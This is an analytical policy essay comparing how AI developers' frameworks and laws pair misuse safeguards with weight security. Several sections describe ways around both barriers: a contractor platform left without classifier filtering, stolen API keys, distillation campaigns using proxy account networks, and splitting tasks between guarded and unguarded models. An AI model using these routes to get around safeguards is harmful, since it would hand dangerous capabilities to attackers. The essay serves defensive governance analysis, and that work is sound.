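In October 2024, Anthropic rewrote its policy to give each capability threshold its own list of required protections, so a model could need stronger security without needing stronger safeguards. By May 2025, version 2.2 of the policy had four thresholds.

| What the model can do | Safeguards | Weight security |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | ASL-3 | ASL-3 |
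| Substantially improve the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state | ASL-4 expected | ASL-4 expected |
| Fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher | No set standard | ASL-3 |
| Dramatically speed up AI progress | No set standard | At least ASL-4 |

ASL-4 security was meant to stop theft by states, though Anthropic had not yet worked out the details. For the two research thresholds, the company replaced the safeguards standard with a written case that it had dealt with the risk that the model would pursue harmful goals of its own.

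The fear that the AI itself will commit sabotage explains why a written case is required, but not why the weights need guarding. Anthropic's 2023 policy gave a better reason to guard them. Its early thoughts on ASL-4 described a research model whose weights would be "a massive boost to a malicious AI development program". Safeguards would do little to stop someone who stole the weights for such a program, because most AI research looks harmless. Requiring security alone therefore suits this danger quite well.

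Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework set no threshold for hacking. Anthropic listed it as an ability to keep under review, partly because it might also benefit defenders. As a result, no rule paired misuse safeguards with weight security for hacking, the danger that most clearly exposes both to the same attackers.

### What happened if one barrier was missing

Under Version 2.2, Anthropic's response depended on which ASL-3 protection it couldn't provide, even with temporary substitutes. If a model lacked the required misuse safeguards, the company would withdraw it and offer a less capable one. If the model lacked the required security, the company would delete the weights and pause the training of any model at least as capable until the security was in place.

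According to a footnote, ASL-3 security alone was enough for training to continue, even if the safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic could therefore keep a dangerous model that had good security but no safeguards. It could not keep one without security, even if the safeguards were good. In this respect weight security came first, which fits the first half of the weakest-link argument. The second half doesn't apply to a model with no outside users.

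Employees and contractors can still misuse such a model. For internal use, version 2.0 of the policy had required access controls and monitoring instead of the intensive jailbreak testing required for public models. Anthropic overlooked contractors in its February 2026 risk assessment, which shows how easily a company can lose track of this kind of access.

Anthropic expected deletion to be rare because a temporary measure, such as moving the weights to an isolated network or blocking a model's answers on one subject, would usually be enough. The company also left some room for error in its capability tests, in case someone stole a model in the following months and improved it, or a customer improved one through Anthropic's fine-tuning service.

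### The first use of ASL-3

Anthropic first turned on both parts of ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model needed them, but it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, and its policy was to treat such a model as if it had. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some tests related to weapons, and that some outside testers said it behaved unlike any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4 had improved less and did not approach the threshold.

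The two parts started together but did not cover the same dangers. The threshold concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while the classifier guard at first covered only biological ones. Weight security covers everything a model can do. A developer that discovers a new kind of misuse has to build or retrain a classifier for it, but may not have to change its security unless the new danger attracts more capable thieves. A framework can therefore require both protections on the same day and still leave some kinds of misuse without a classifier.

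Anthropic expected its first attempt to be imperfect, so it wanted to start early and gain experience before the protections became essential. It could still turn them off if further tests showed that Opus 4 didn't need them.

### Plans and recommendations in version 3

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Those recommendations tie misuse safeguards and weight security together more closely than any earlier version of the policy did. At three of the four new thresholds, a developer should make a strong argument that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe "via their usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights".

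This standard is close to the weakest-link argument, since a developer must close both routes to meet it. It also applies to research automation, for which version 2.2 required only security. The attacker the developer must stop differs by threshold.

| Threshold | Attackers to stop by either route | Security recommended for the industry | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and fairly small teams | Precautions against opportunistic theft | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections |
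| Help with new chemical or biological weapons | Well-resourced teams | Roughly SL4 | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses |
| Automated AI research | Any user or team, including those backed by leading states | Roughly SL4 | Security research, closer monitoring, and better testing of the model and its safeguards |

The remaining threshold concerns sabotage by AI systems and has no recommendation about theft.

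Anthropic still commits to ASL-3 on its own, including classifier guards at least as robust as its first ones. But it says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally". Version 2.2 of its framework required security against states for models that dramatically speed up AI progress, while version 3 only recommends it, at roughly SL4.

The recommendation for known weapons is surprisingly weak on security. Safeguards should be hard to get around reliably and for long, but the weights need only precautions against opportunistic theft, which would do little against a criminal gang that plans its theft. Anthropic's own ASL-3 security is meant to stop such gangs, so the company commits to stronger security than it recommends for others.

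The policy also contains promises that depend on competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) sets out three cases:

- If Anthropic has a model past the research threshold, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their protection, and delay its own work until it does.
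- If one competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay anything.

The first two promises could make SL4 a condition again, but they don't apply in the most likely situation, where several companies are close together and some have weak protection.

### Moving thresholds

Two later revisions changed when the SL4 recommendation applies. In version 3.0, from February, the threshold for new weapons was a model that could significantly help threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Version 3.3, from May 2026, changed this to a model that could replace one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. It also covers catastrophes comparable to Covid-19, not only those far worse. A model can greatly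 help a team without replacing its best scientist, so Anthropic could say in August that its models fell short of the new threshold, although they might already give such teams significant help. Under the February wording, it would have been much harder for Anthropic to say that the SL4 recommendation didn't yet apply.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, defines the research threshold in two ways. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is AI progress at twice both the rate expected without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate seen without it. This second definition applies only if automation plausibly explains much of the increase and seems likely to speed up progress further.

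On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock market listing that it had met the second definition (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The company based its decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold by itself, though it was uncertain about this.

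METR, an outside nonprofit with access to unpublished data, had already found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private report's figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of two. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

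A finding of this kind would have required at least ASL-4 security for the models concerned under version 2.2, whereas under version 3.4 it leads to Anthropic's own plan and a recommendation of SL4 that the company has not promised to follow. The finding was the first real test of this change, which Anthropic had made less than nine months earlier.

### Uneven progress on the two barriers

Anthropic's plan for the research threshold includes work on both misuse safeguards and weight security, but the results so far are easier to see for safeguards. One goal was to develop an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would do at least as well as everyone in its reward programme combined. The company hoped this would help it stay ahead of even state-sponsored teams trying to bypass its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met this goal on 6 October 2026,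 almost three months early. It built an automated system and compared it with the reward programmes it had run against its biological-weapons classifiers from April to September.

On security, the plan calls for "moonshot" projects, which research unconventional ways to protect weights from the world's best-resourced attackers. Anthropic had launched these projects by early April (Anthropic, 2026), but starting research is far short of being able to stop those attackers.

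The difference matters because a state can probably either jailbreak a model or steal its weights. If safeguards block its jailbreaks but its hackers can still steal the weights, the state may turn to theft, as in the earlier example where jailbreaking became more expensive than theft.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks for the company's latest model. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that the company was delaying training to strengthen security and alignment (making a model act as its developers intend). *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described a delay to the model's release, with limits on employees' use of it. The difference matters for weight security because delaying training postpones the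 creation of more valuable weights that could be stolen, while delaying release leaves finished weights on the company's servers.

Johnson also quotes Amodei on an earlier pause, when the company held back new models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that it thought more capable models needed. So Anthropic has sometimes paused because a single barrier fell short, and has accepted commercial costs to do so. Amodei said the latest delay was meant to hold the company to a higher standard and was not caused by any particular security incident. Version 3.1 had made clear that the company may pause even when none of its promises requires it. A voluntary pause can be as effective as a required one, but outsiders can't count on the company to pause voluntarily again.

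### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI. Each has a High threshold and a Critical one. A model that reaches High for any of the three needs strong weight security, but it needs misuse safeguards before public release only if it reaches High for weapons or cyberattacks. At Critical, OpenAI committed to halt further development until it had worked out what protection would be good enough.

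This is close to Anthropic's version 2.2, but OpenAI made an important improvement by giving hacking its own threshold and requiring both misuse safeguards and weight security there. A pairing rule is most useful for hacking because criminal gangs might be able to get past either barrier.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3, September 2025) sets security and safeguard requirements separately. For security, it uses RAND's scale and recommends roughly SL2 for models that could greatly help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. For safeguards, the company prepares a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level, before it makes such a model generally available. It extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach the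 AI research thresholds.

SL2 is too low to stop crime syndicates and corrupt insiders, the thieves most likely to sell a stolen model. Google's actual security may be far better than its framework recommends, but the framework would allow a model to have excellent safeguards against misuse by amateurs and weight security that a capable gang could defeat.

A company that publishes a model's weights gives up misuse safeguards and weight security at once, so its framework has to concentrate on whether to publish at all. Under Meta's 2025 *Frontier AI Framework*, if a model reached the high-risk threshold for weapons or cyberattacks, the company would not release it and would restrict access to a small group. At the critical threshold, Meta would stop development and protect the model from theft as far as was feasible.

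| Framework | Help with known weapons | Automated AI research | Can a model have one barrier without the other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | Both barriers, at ASL-3 | Security, at ASL-3 and then at least ASL-4 | Yes, security alone is enough for training and for the research thresholds |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | Both, at ASL-3 | Both recommended for the industry, with security near SL4 | Not under the recommendations, but the company hasn't promised to meet them all |
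| OpenAI (2025) | Both, for models offered to the public | Security at High, a halt at Critical | Yes, security alone is enough before public release and at High for research |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | A safety case and security near SL2 | A safety case and security near SL3 or SL4 | They are separate, so one can be much stronger than the other |
| Meta (2025) | No release, and restricted access | No threshold | Publishing the weights gives up both |

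When these frameworks require only one of the two barriers, it is usually security. None of them exempts a dangerous hosted model from weight security because it is easy to jailbreak. Developers have in effect adopted the first half of the weakest-link argument and ignored the second. That is mostly sensible, because a stolen copy is worth much more to a state or a rival company than a jailbroken account. But it also means that no framework requires a developer to fix its safeguards before spending more on security, even where jailbreaks cost a few hundred dollars.

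### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to reduce systemic risks, meaning risks that could affect society on a large scale. It also requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and the hardware that holds it. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

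The Code covers the two barriers in separate commitments. For safety, a company has to choose measures suited to the risk, such as filtering training data, monitoring inputs and outputs, or releasing a model in stages. The measures must hold up under adversarial pressure, including jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks. For security, the company has to name the attackers it intends to stop, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders, and adopt measures that meet this goal. The security duty lasts until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them. The Code doesn't require any particular level on RAND's scale, and a company that aims to stop only non-state attackers has to justify that choice by its model's abilities.

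The security commitment exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The safety commitment has no such exemption, so a company could have a duty to maintain safeguards on an older hosted model but no duty under the Code to guard its weights.

The exemption makes sense because a thief has little reason to steal a model when a better one is free. This holds even though, as a simple reading of the weakest-link argument implies, a thief could take the unguarded model and remove its safeguards. The case for the exemption is weaker when the hosted model is worse overall but better at something dangerous, for example because the open-weight model's publisher filtered biology out of its training data. Comparing the models' specific dangerous abilities would be safer than comparing their general capability.

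### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and how it will "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

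The law sets no minimum standard for misuse safeguards or weight security. A developer that described modest security honestly and kept to it would comply, even if a criminal gang could steal its best model. But the law adds a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking the published framework, which gives some legal force to promises that used to be voluntary. The company still decides what to promise. Anthropic, for example, calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and deals with SB 53 in separate compliance documents.

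The two sets of rules also differ on when a theft must be reported. Under SB 53, a company must report stolen weights to the state as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury. Signatories of the European Code must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the loss of weights, within days. Early reporting is more useful here because a stolen copy does most of its damage after it spreads, and by the time someone has been hurt it may be far too late to find every copy.

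Amodei has called for a stricter law that would block the training or deployment of models past certain thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", Ortutay reports. Johnson reports that he suggested a federal centre could decide when a pause is warranted. Such a law would require developers to have both misuse safeguards and weight security before going ahead. Neither SB 53 nor the Code sets fixed standards for both that developers must meet before they proceed. The law would also remove Anthropic's main stated reason for refusing to bind itself to SL4, since its American competitors would face the same rule.

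### If no company can keep out a determined state

In 2024, RAND thought that SL5, the top security level, was not yet achievable, and in February 2026 Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic also described it as out of reach. A framework that requires SL5 for training therefore commits the developer to stop training, perhaps for years.

This only partly explains why Anthropic turned state-level security into a recommendation, because the level it recommends is SL4, one below the level RAND thought unachievable. Anthropic did acknowledge in version 2.2 that dramatic acceleration might need more than ASL-4, so it may eventually have faced an SL5 requirement. But the reason it gave in version 3.0 is a collective action problem. If one developer paused to build stronger protection while others carried on without it, the developers with the weakest protection would set the pace, and the careful developer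 would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen.

The argument has some force for weight security in particular, because a state that wants a powerful model can choose which company to steal it from. If several companies have similar models, the state can target the one with the worst security. Society then benefits little if the others reach SL4, just as extra work by the more willing builders of Varian's city wall adds little protection.

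It applies less well to a company in the lead, because a thief who wants the best model can't get it from a competitor. Anthropic accounts for this by promising to delay if it is clearly ahead, but it can drop the promise once it no longer believes its lead is significant. Even a lead of a few months could make its weights the most attractive target, but that is probably too short to meet the promise's condition that no competitor will soon have a similar model.

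A company could also have kept a firm commitment to reach SL4 by a certain date without promising to stop all training until then. Version 3 has something like this in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals with target dates against which Anthropic grades itself. Anthropic says these are not hard commitments, but it promises to try not to weaken goals merely because it can't meet them.

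Critics disagree about whether the change was an improvement. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that it broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, takes a more favourable view in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It thinks being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice. It values the openness of the new roadmaps and risk reports, although these still rely mostly on self-reporting. It worries most that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adding anything in return.

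GovAI is right that an impossible promise protects nobody. If Anthropic had kept the old rule and then reached the research threshold without state-level security, it would have had a strong incentive to redefine the threshold or exaggerate its security. But that doesn't answer thezvi's complaint. A promise to stop is most useful when the company would lose a lot by stopping, and employees, customers and lawmakers may have supported Anthropic because they believed it would stop. GovAI's overall judgement depended on how Anthropic carried out the new policy, and the record so far is mixed. The company admitted that it had reached the threshold and soon afterwards delayed a model, but Zinner found no announcement of the first decision outside the prospectus, and readers can't check the forecasts behind it.

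As long as states can still steal a developer's weights, the developer should keep the safeguards that stop everyone else, but it has less reason to spend heavily on stopping jailbreaks that only a state could find. That money would do more good spent on protecting the weights from thieves who would sell them, or on leaving the most dangerous knowledge out of the model.

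## Do other routes make both barriers matter less?

An attacker who can neither jailbreak a hosted model nor steal its weights may get the same help another way. If so, premise 8 of the weakest-link argument is false, and strengthening both barriers achieves less than it seems to. The attacker could go through the developer's own service, where trusted customers and contractors have used models without a classifier guard. The attacker could also use a different model, either one trained on the hosted model's answers or one that anyone can download.

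Let r be the chance that attackers get the help by some other route within a year, independently of the first two. The earlier formula becomes:

chance of a breach = 1 − (1 − j)(1 − t)(1 − r)

With j at 10%, cutting t from 20% to 10% lowered the chance of a breach by nine percentage points. If r is 50%, the same cut lowers the chance by 4.5 points. Another route therefore reduces the value of both barriers by the same proportion, and makes them worthless only if it is certain to work.

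### Customers who work without a guard

Safeguards strict enough to stop a weapon-maker also hinder researchers who study dangerous germs, so developers exempt some customers. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes up to 10,000 exemptions at a large life sciences company and a few hundred other exempt users. It also describes Claude Gov, a version for people with US Secret or Top Secret clearances, which runs on isolated government networks and does not need classifier safeguards. Anthropic set no limit on the number of Claude Gov users and noted that millions of people hold such clearances.

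An exempt user doesn't need a jailbreak and gets full-quality answers. Protection then depends on vetting, which Anthropic does by hand. In November 2025 it stopped exempting entire large organisations and began exempting only employees who could show they needed an exemption. It also started asking whether an organisation's work could substantially raise the overall risk of harm.

Most of these people are unlikely to be the amateur weapon-maker in Anthropic's threat model, since many already have the training the model would supply. The exemptions are more dangerous if an outsider gets hold of one. Anthropic expects to grant more of them over time, so this route will probably widen as the models become more useful to biologists.

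### Eleven months without the filters

Developers pay many contractors to converse with their models and rate the answers, which are then used for training. Anthropic's guard launched in May 2025 but did not run on any of these contractors' traffic until April 2026. According to The Next Web's account of the company's August 2026 risk report, about 50,000 people had this access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging.

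Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors could not have screened out even the individuals and small groups the guard is meant to stop. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job at one of them, for example as a red-teamer, someone who tests a model by trying to make it misbehave. For eleven months, an attacker might therefore have got unguarded help by taking such a job.

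In February Anthropic had described regular tests that send the same prompts through Amazon's, Google's and its own services to check that the guard blocks the same content on each. Such tests find gaps only on the services they cover, and the company had overlooked the contractors' platforms.

After Anthropic learned of the gap, it had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message sent through the platforms. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either a good or a bad purpose. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

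This is good evidence about contractors in general but weaker evidence about the most likely attacker, someone who took a red-teaming job to get help with a weapon. Staff read about 8% of the 378 transcripts. If the attacker had left 50 of them, the sample would almost certainly have included one, but it would have looked much like the work the person was paid to do. The fact that the conversations were short is also only mildly reassuring. Anthropic thinks a novice would need dozens of queries, which could be spread over many short conversations, and the contractors averaged about 2,700 exchanges each.

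thezvi thinks anyone who claimed to have beaten Anthropic's classifiers would probably have avoided them altogether rather than used a jailbreak to get past them. Anthropic now thinks it more likely that similar gaps exist elsewhere. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a related precaution, controls that stop employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker protections than usual.

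### Stolen access keys

Programs that use a hosted model identify themselves with an API key, a long password tied to a customer's account. Anyone who steals the key can use the model in that customer's name. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters who collected AI keys during their break-ins. They used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The report also describes a politically motivated hacker who used stolen keys.

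A thief who steals an ordinary customer's key avoids vetting, because the developer already knows that customer, and is awkward to ban, because closing the account also cuts off the victim. The guard still applies to the thief's requests. A key stolen from an exempt organisation is far more valuable because it also gets the thief past the guard. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch criminal markets for leaked keys from exempt organisations in particular.

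Contractors got such access without breaking into a customer. According to The Next Web, an outside tip in April 2026 led Anthropic to discover that a few people at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key. For roughly two weeks the key gave them access to Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable models, with no safeguard against biological misuse, though nobody took any weights. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

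Two or three weeks is less than the months of guidance that Anthropic thinks a novice would need, but it is plenty of time to write an exploit or extract a detailed plan. The developer could have prevented these cases, like the contractor gap, fairly cheaply. Checking which accounts bypass the guard, or logging what they do, costs little compared with trying to keep out a foreign intelligence service. Under the earlier spending rule, a developer should close such holes before paying for another small improvement to either barrier.

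### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, or training another model on a hosted model's answers, requires neither a jailbreak nor stolen weights. It takes many questions, and the new model improves at the kinds of tasks they cover. Answers that include the hosted model's intermediate reasoning are especially useful, and the Frontier Model Forum calls them a prime target.

Companies often distil their own models to make cheaper ones. Anthropic uses the term "distillation attack" for unauthorised, systematic extraction that gets around its controls, such as restrictions on where people may use Claude.

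In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed three such campaigns. According to The Hacker News (2026), a single proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests to hide it. The network's operators replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. Anthropic caught the Chinese developer MiniMax while its campaign was still running. The National CIO Review's *Claude AI Model Extraction* reports that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. A few weeks before Anthropic's disclosure, Google reported that it had disrupted attempts to extract Gemini's reasoning that used more than 100,000 prompts.

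Anthropic's September threat report covers seven kinds of abuse, including distillation. The only misuse it describes of Anthropic's strongest models, the Fable and Mythos class, was one case of illicit distillation. It found nobody using them for hacking or weapons. We would expect this pattern from safeguards that look for dangerous requests, because someone copying a model can learn a lot from ordinary programming and reasoning tasks.

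A distilled copy has none of the original's external safeguards, and Anthropic warned in February that it may not keep those built into the model either. SecurityBrief Asia reports that Anthropic also worries that publishing such copies would spread the danger. But because the original's safeguards withhold dangerous answers from the copier, distillation probably transfers general programming skill better than knowledge of dangerous germs. Programming skill is most of what a hacker needs. Access without safeguards removes that limit on what can be copied, which is why thezvi worried more about distillation than about weapons when contractors got hold of Mythos Preview.

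Anthropic's defences include classifiers to detect traffic patterns that suggest copying, stricter checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, and changes that make the model's outputs less useful as training data. Some defences also disadvantage honest users. If a developer hides its model's reasoning to prevent copying, customers can't see it either when they want to check how the model reached an answer.

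### How far behind are open-weight models?

An open-weight model as capable as the hosted one would make the hosted model's misuse safeguards and weight security nearly irrelevant. The usual way to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones is to take the best open-weight score on a test and find how long ago a closed model first reached it.

On 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon Ergo 177 days behind. Most other recent estimates are between four and five months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an average of about four months from the research group Epoch AI. It also makes its own estimate from METR's data on how long a task, measured by the time it takes people, models can complete. *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) compared open and closed models on 18 benchmarks.

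| Estimate | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro against earlier closed models | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo against earlier closed models | 177 days |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, cited by Mozilla | General capability index, average gap | About 4 months |
| Dborin, June 2026 | Average over 18 benchmarks | Just under 5 months |

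Mozilla's figure also shows roughly what a few months' lead means in practice. The length of the tasks that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. A lead of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a doubling, so at any moment the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times (2 to the power 0.8) as long as the best open models can.

Mozilla found that open-weight models were doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, the open models would catch up in about 11 months. But such projections can be unreliable. In June 2026, Dborin projected from one popular index that the gap would close on 3 December. When he repeated the exercise on all 18 benchmarks, he found that the average gap had hardly changed over the whole period. On 3 December, Raschka still measured a lag of three months.

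Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, add that each benchmark suits models from a particular period, so a fixed set measures the gap poorly over several years. None of these estimates directly measures how much a model helps with weapons, and a model trained on filtered data could lag much further behind in biology.

The lag behind developers' private models is also longer than the lag behind the models they sell. In August Anthropic disclosed Model 2, an internal model that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and that the company had no plans to release. On Anthropic's test of diagnosing problems from its own research, Model 2 solved 62.8% and Mythos 5 solved 50.3%, according to thezvi. Outsiders can't distil a model like this because they can't query it.

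### Two models used together

An attacker may not have to wait for open-weight models to catch up. Dividing a project between a strong hosted model and a weaker model without safeguards may get them further than using either alone. The hosted model will refuse the dangerous parts but help with parts that look innocent, while the weaker model will attempt any part but fail at the hardest ones. This requires no jailbreak or stolen weights, and each request that the hosted model's developer sees may be ordinary.

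How well this works depends on whether the hard parts of the project look harmless. In hacking they often do, since much of the difficulty is in understanding and debugging software, which the developer's honest customers also do routinely. In biology the hard parts are more likely to be subjects the safeguards cover. Anthropic says its restrictions there are broad, which leaves less for an attacker to ask about.

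Broader safeguards obstruct more legitimate researchers, who then need exemptions, and each exemption gives misusers another possible way in. So a developer can't deal with combined use just by broadening its safeguards.

The weaker model can also be a closed one. In February Anthropic was still selling several older or smaller models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, under its lighter ASL-2 protections, which rely on trained refusals and have no real-time guard. It reasoned that these models would add little catastrophic risk even if attackers had full access to them. That may well be right for each model used alone, but the argument is weaker when an attacker uses one of them to fill in what a stronger model has refused. Testing models one at a time can't show whether it holds in that case.

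Combining a guarded model with an unguarded one is most dangerous when the gap in capability between them is moderate. If the unguarded model is very weak, it can't complete its part of the task, and if it is nearly as good as the guarded one, the attacker hardly needs the guarded one. When the gap is moderate, the published lags overstate how long an attacker has to wait.

### The case for giving up on both barriers

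Together, these routes suggest an argument against spending on either barrier. An attacker might use a stolen key, buy a jailbreak for a rival's model for $58, or wait a few months for a free model of the same quality. If one of these is always easier than attacking the developer's own barriers, strengthening those barriers doesn't change what attackers can do. The European Code's exemption for models no better than an open-weight one rests on similar reasoning about weight security.

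The sceptic's case is strongest for abilities that are no longer new. If open-weight models stayed four or five months behind the best hosted models, they matched the general ability of Claude Opus 4, the first model under ASL-3, in the autumn of 2025. Unless their publishers had filtered out the biology, the protections on Opus 4 then achieved little. At any time, such protections mostly guard the abilities that the newest hosted models have and the best open-weight models lack.

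That difference can still be worth a lot. Suppose a model's open release would add one percentage point a year to the chance of a pandemic as bad as Covid-19. Anthropic's February report cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, including deaths and illness. Delaying access to the model's abilities by four months would then avoid about $53 billion of expected harm in the United States alone. The one percentage point is invented, but even a hundredth of it would justify spending hundreds of millions of dollars.

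Delay helps more if defenders use the time, as they can in hacking. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders before it offered such abilities more widely, and the project found 10,000 critical software flaws in a month, according to The Next Web. If defenders need six months to repair the flaws that a new model can exploit, a four-month delay cuts the period of danger from six months to two. If a defence takes five years to build, as it may for a new biological threat, the same delay cuts the period from 60 months to 56. Barriers on hosted models give defenders time in both fields, but in biology it will seldom be enough to build a full defence, so it matters more there whether the publishers of open-weight models leave the dangerous knowledge out.

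The barriers are also part of the reason for the lag, which the argument for giving up treats as fixed. If a thief published a leading model's weights, the lag for that model would drop to zero overnight. Distillation probably shortens the lag already. As thezvi notes, Anthropic's August report lists copying among the ways Anthropic's work speeds up AI development elsewhere. If a developer stopped guarding its weights because the lag was only three months, the lag could soon disappear.

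### Marginal and absolute risk

Whether a barrier seems worth having also depends on the point of comparison. Anthropic's risk reports assess each danger in two ways. Marginal risk is the risk Anthropic's models add to what other developers' models already pose. Absolute risk is the risk the whole industry would pose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's.

The effect of one developer adding safeguards can differ greatly from the effect of all developers adding them. Suppose five developers sell equally dangerous models without safeguards, and attackers use them to do 100 units of harm a year. If one developer adds safeguards, the attackers move to the other four and the harm is still 100. Each developer can therefore say truthfully that its marginal risk is zero. If all five add safeguards, the harm might fall to 10, but none would start if each considered only its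 own marginal risk.

The answer also depends on the order in which the developers add guards. Once four of the five have them, the fifth developer's missing guard accounts for 90 of the 100 units. A developer that uses careless rivals as an excuse for having no guard will lose that excuse if the rivals improve, and it may not have a guard ready by then.

Marginal risk also has a baseline that rises. In a trial that Anthropic describes in its February report, people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average. Those who also had Claude Sonnet 4 without its safeguards scored 42%, and those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, though every plan made with Opus 4 still contained critical failures. Opus 4 therefore raised scores about 2.5 times above the internet alone, but only 1.5 times above Sonnet 4. (The margins of error were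 11 to 13 points, so these ratios are rough.)

If a free model as good as Sonnet 4 appeared, a developer that counts only marginal risk would judge Opus 4 by the smaller ratio. If each new model were 1.5 times as helpful to an attacker as the best free one, no single release would look very dangerous, but after five such steps attackers would have more than seven times the help they started with. Comparing every model with a fixed baseline, such as the internet without AI, would show the whole increase.

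Absolute risk has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't measure what a developer's own actions would achieve. A company whose rivals refuse to improve could spend heavily on safeguards or security and protect almost nobody. Marginal risk is the better guide to where its next dollar would do the most good. For a company in the lead, the two measures are closer, since attackers can't get equivalent help from anyone else.

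In February, before it knew about the contractors, Anthropic judged that its contribution to the risk from known weapons was very low by both measures. The contractors' access may have added little risk. But if ten developers each gave unguarded access to 50,000 inadequately screened people, half a million people would have it, and an attacker would need only one of the vendors supplying them to be careless.
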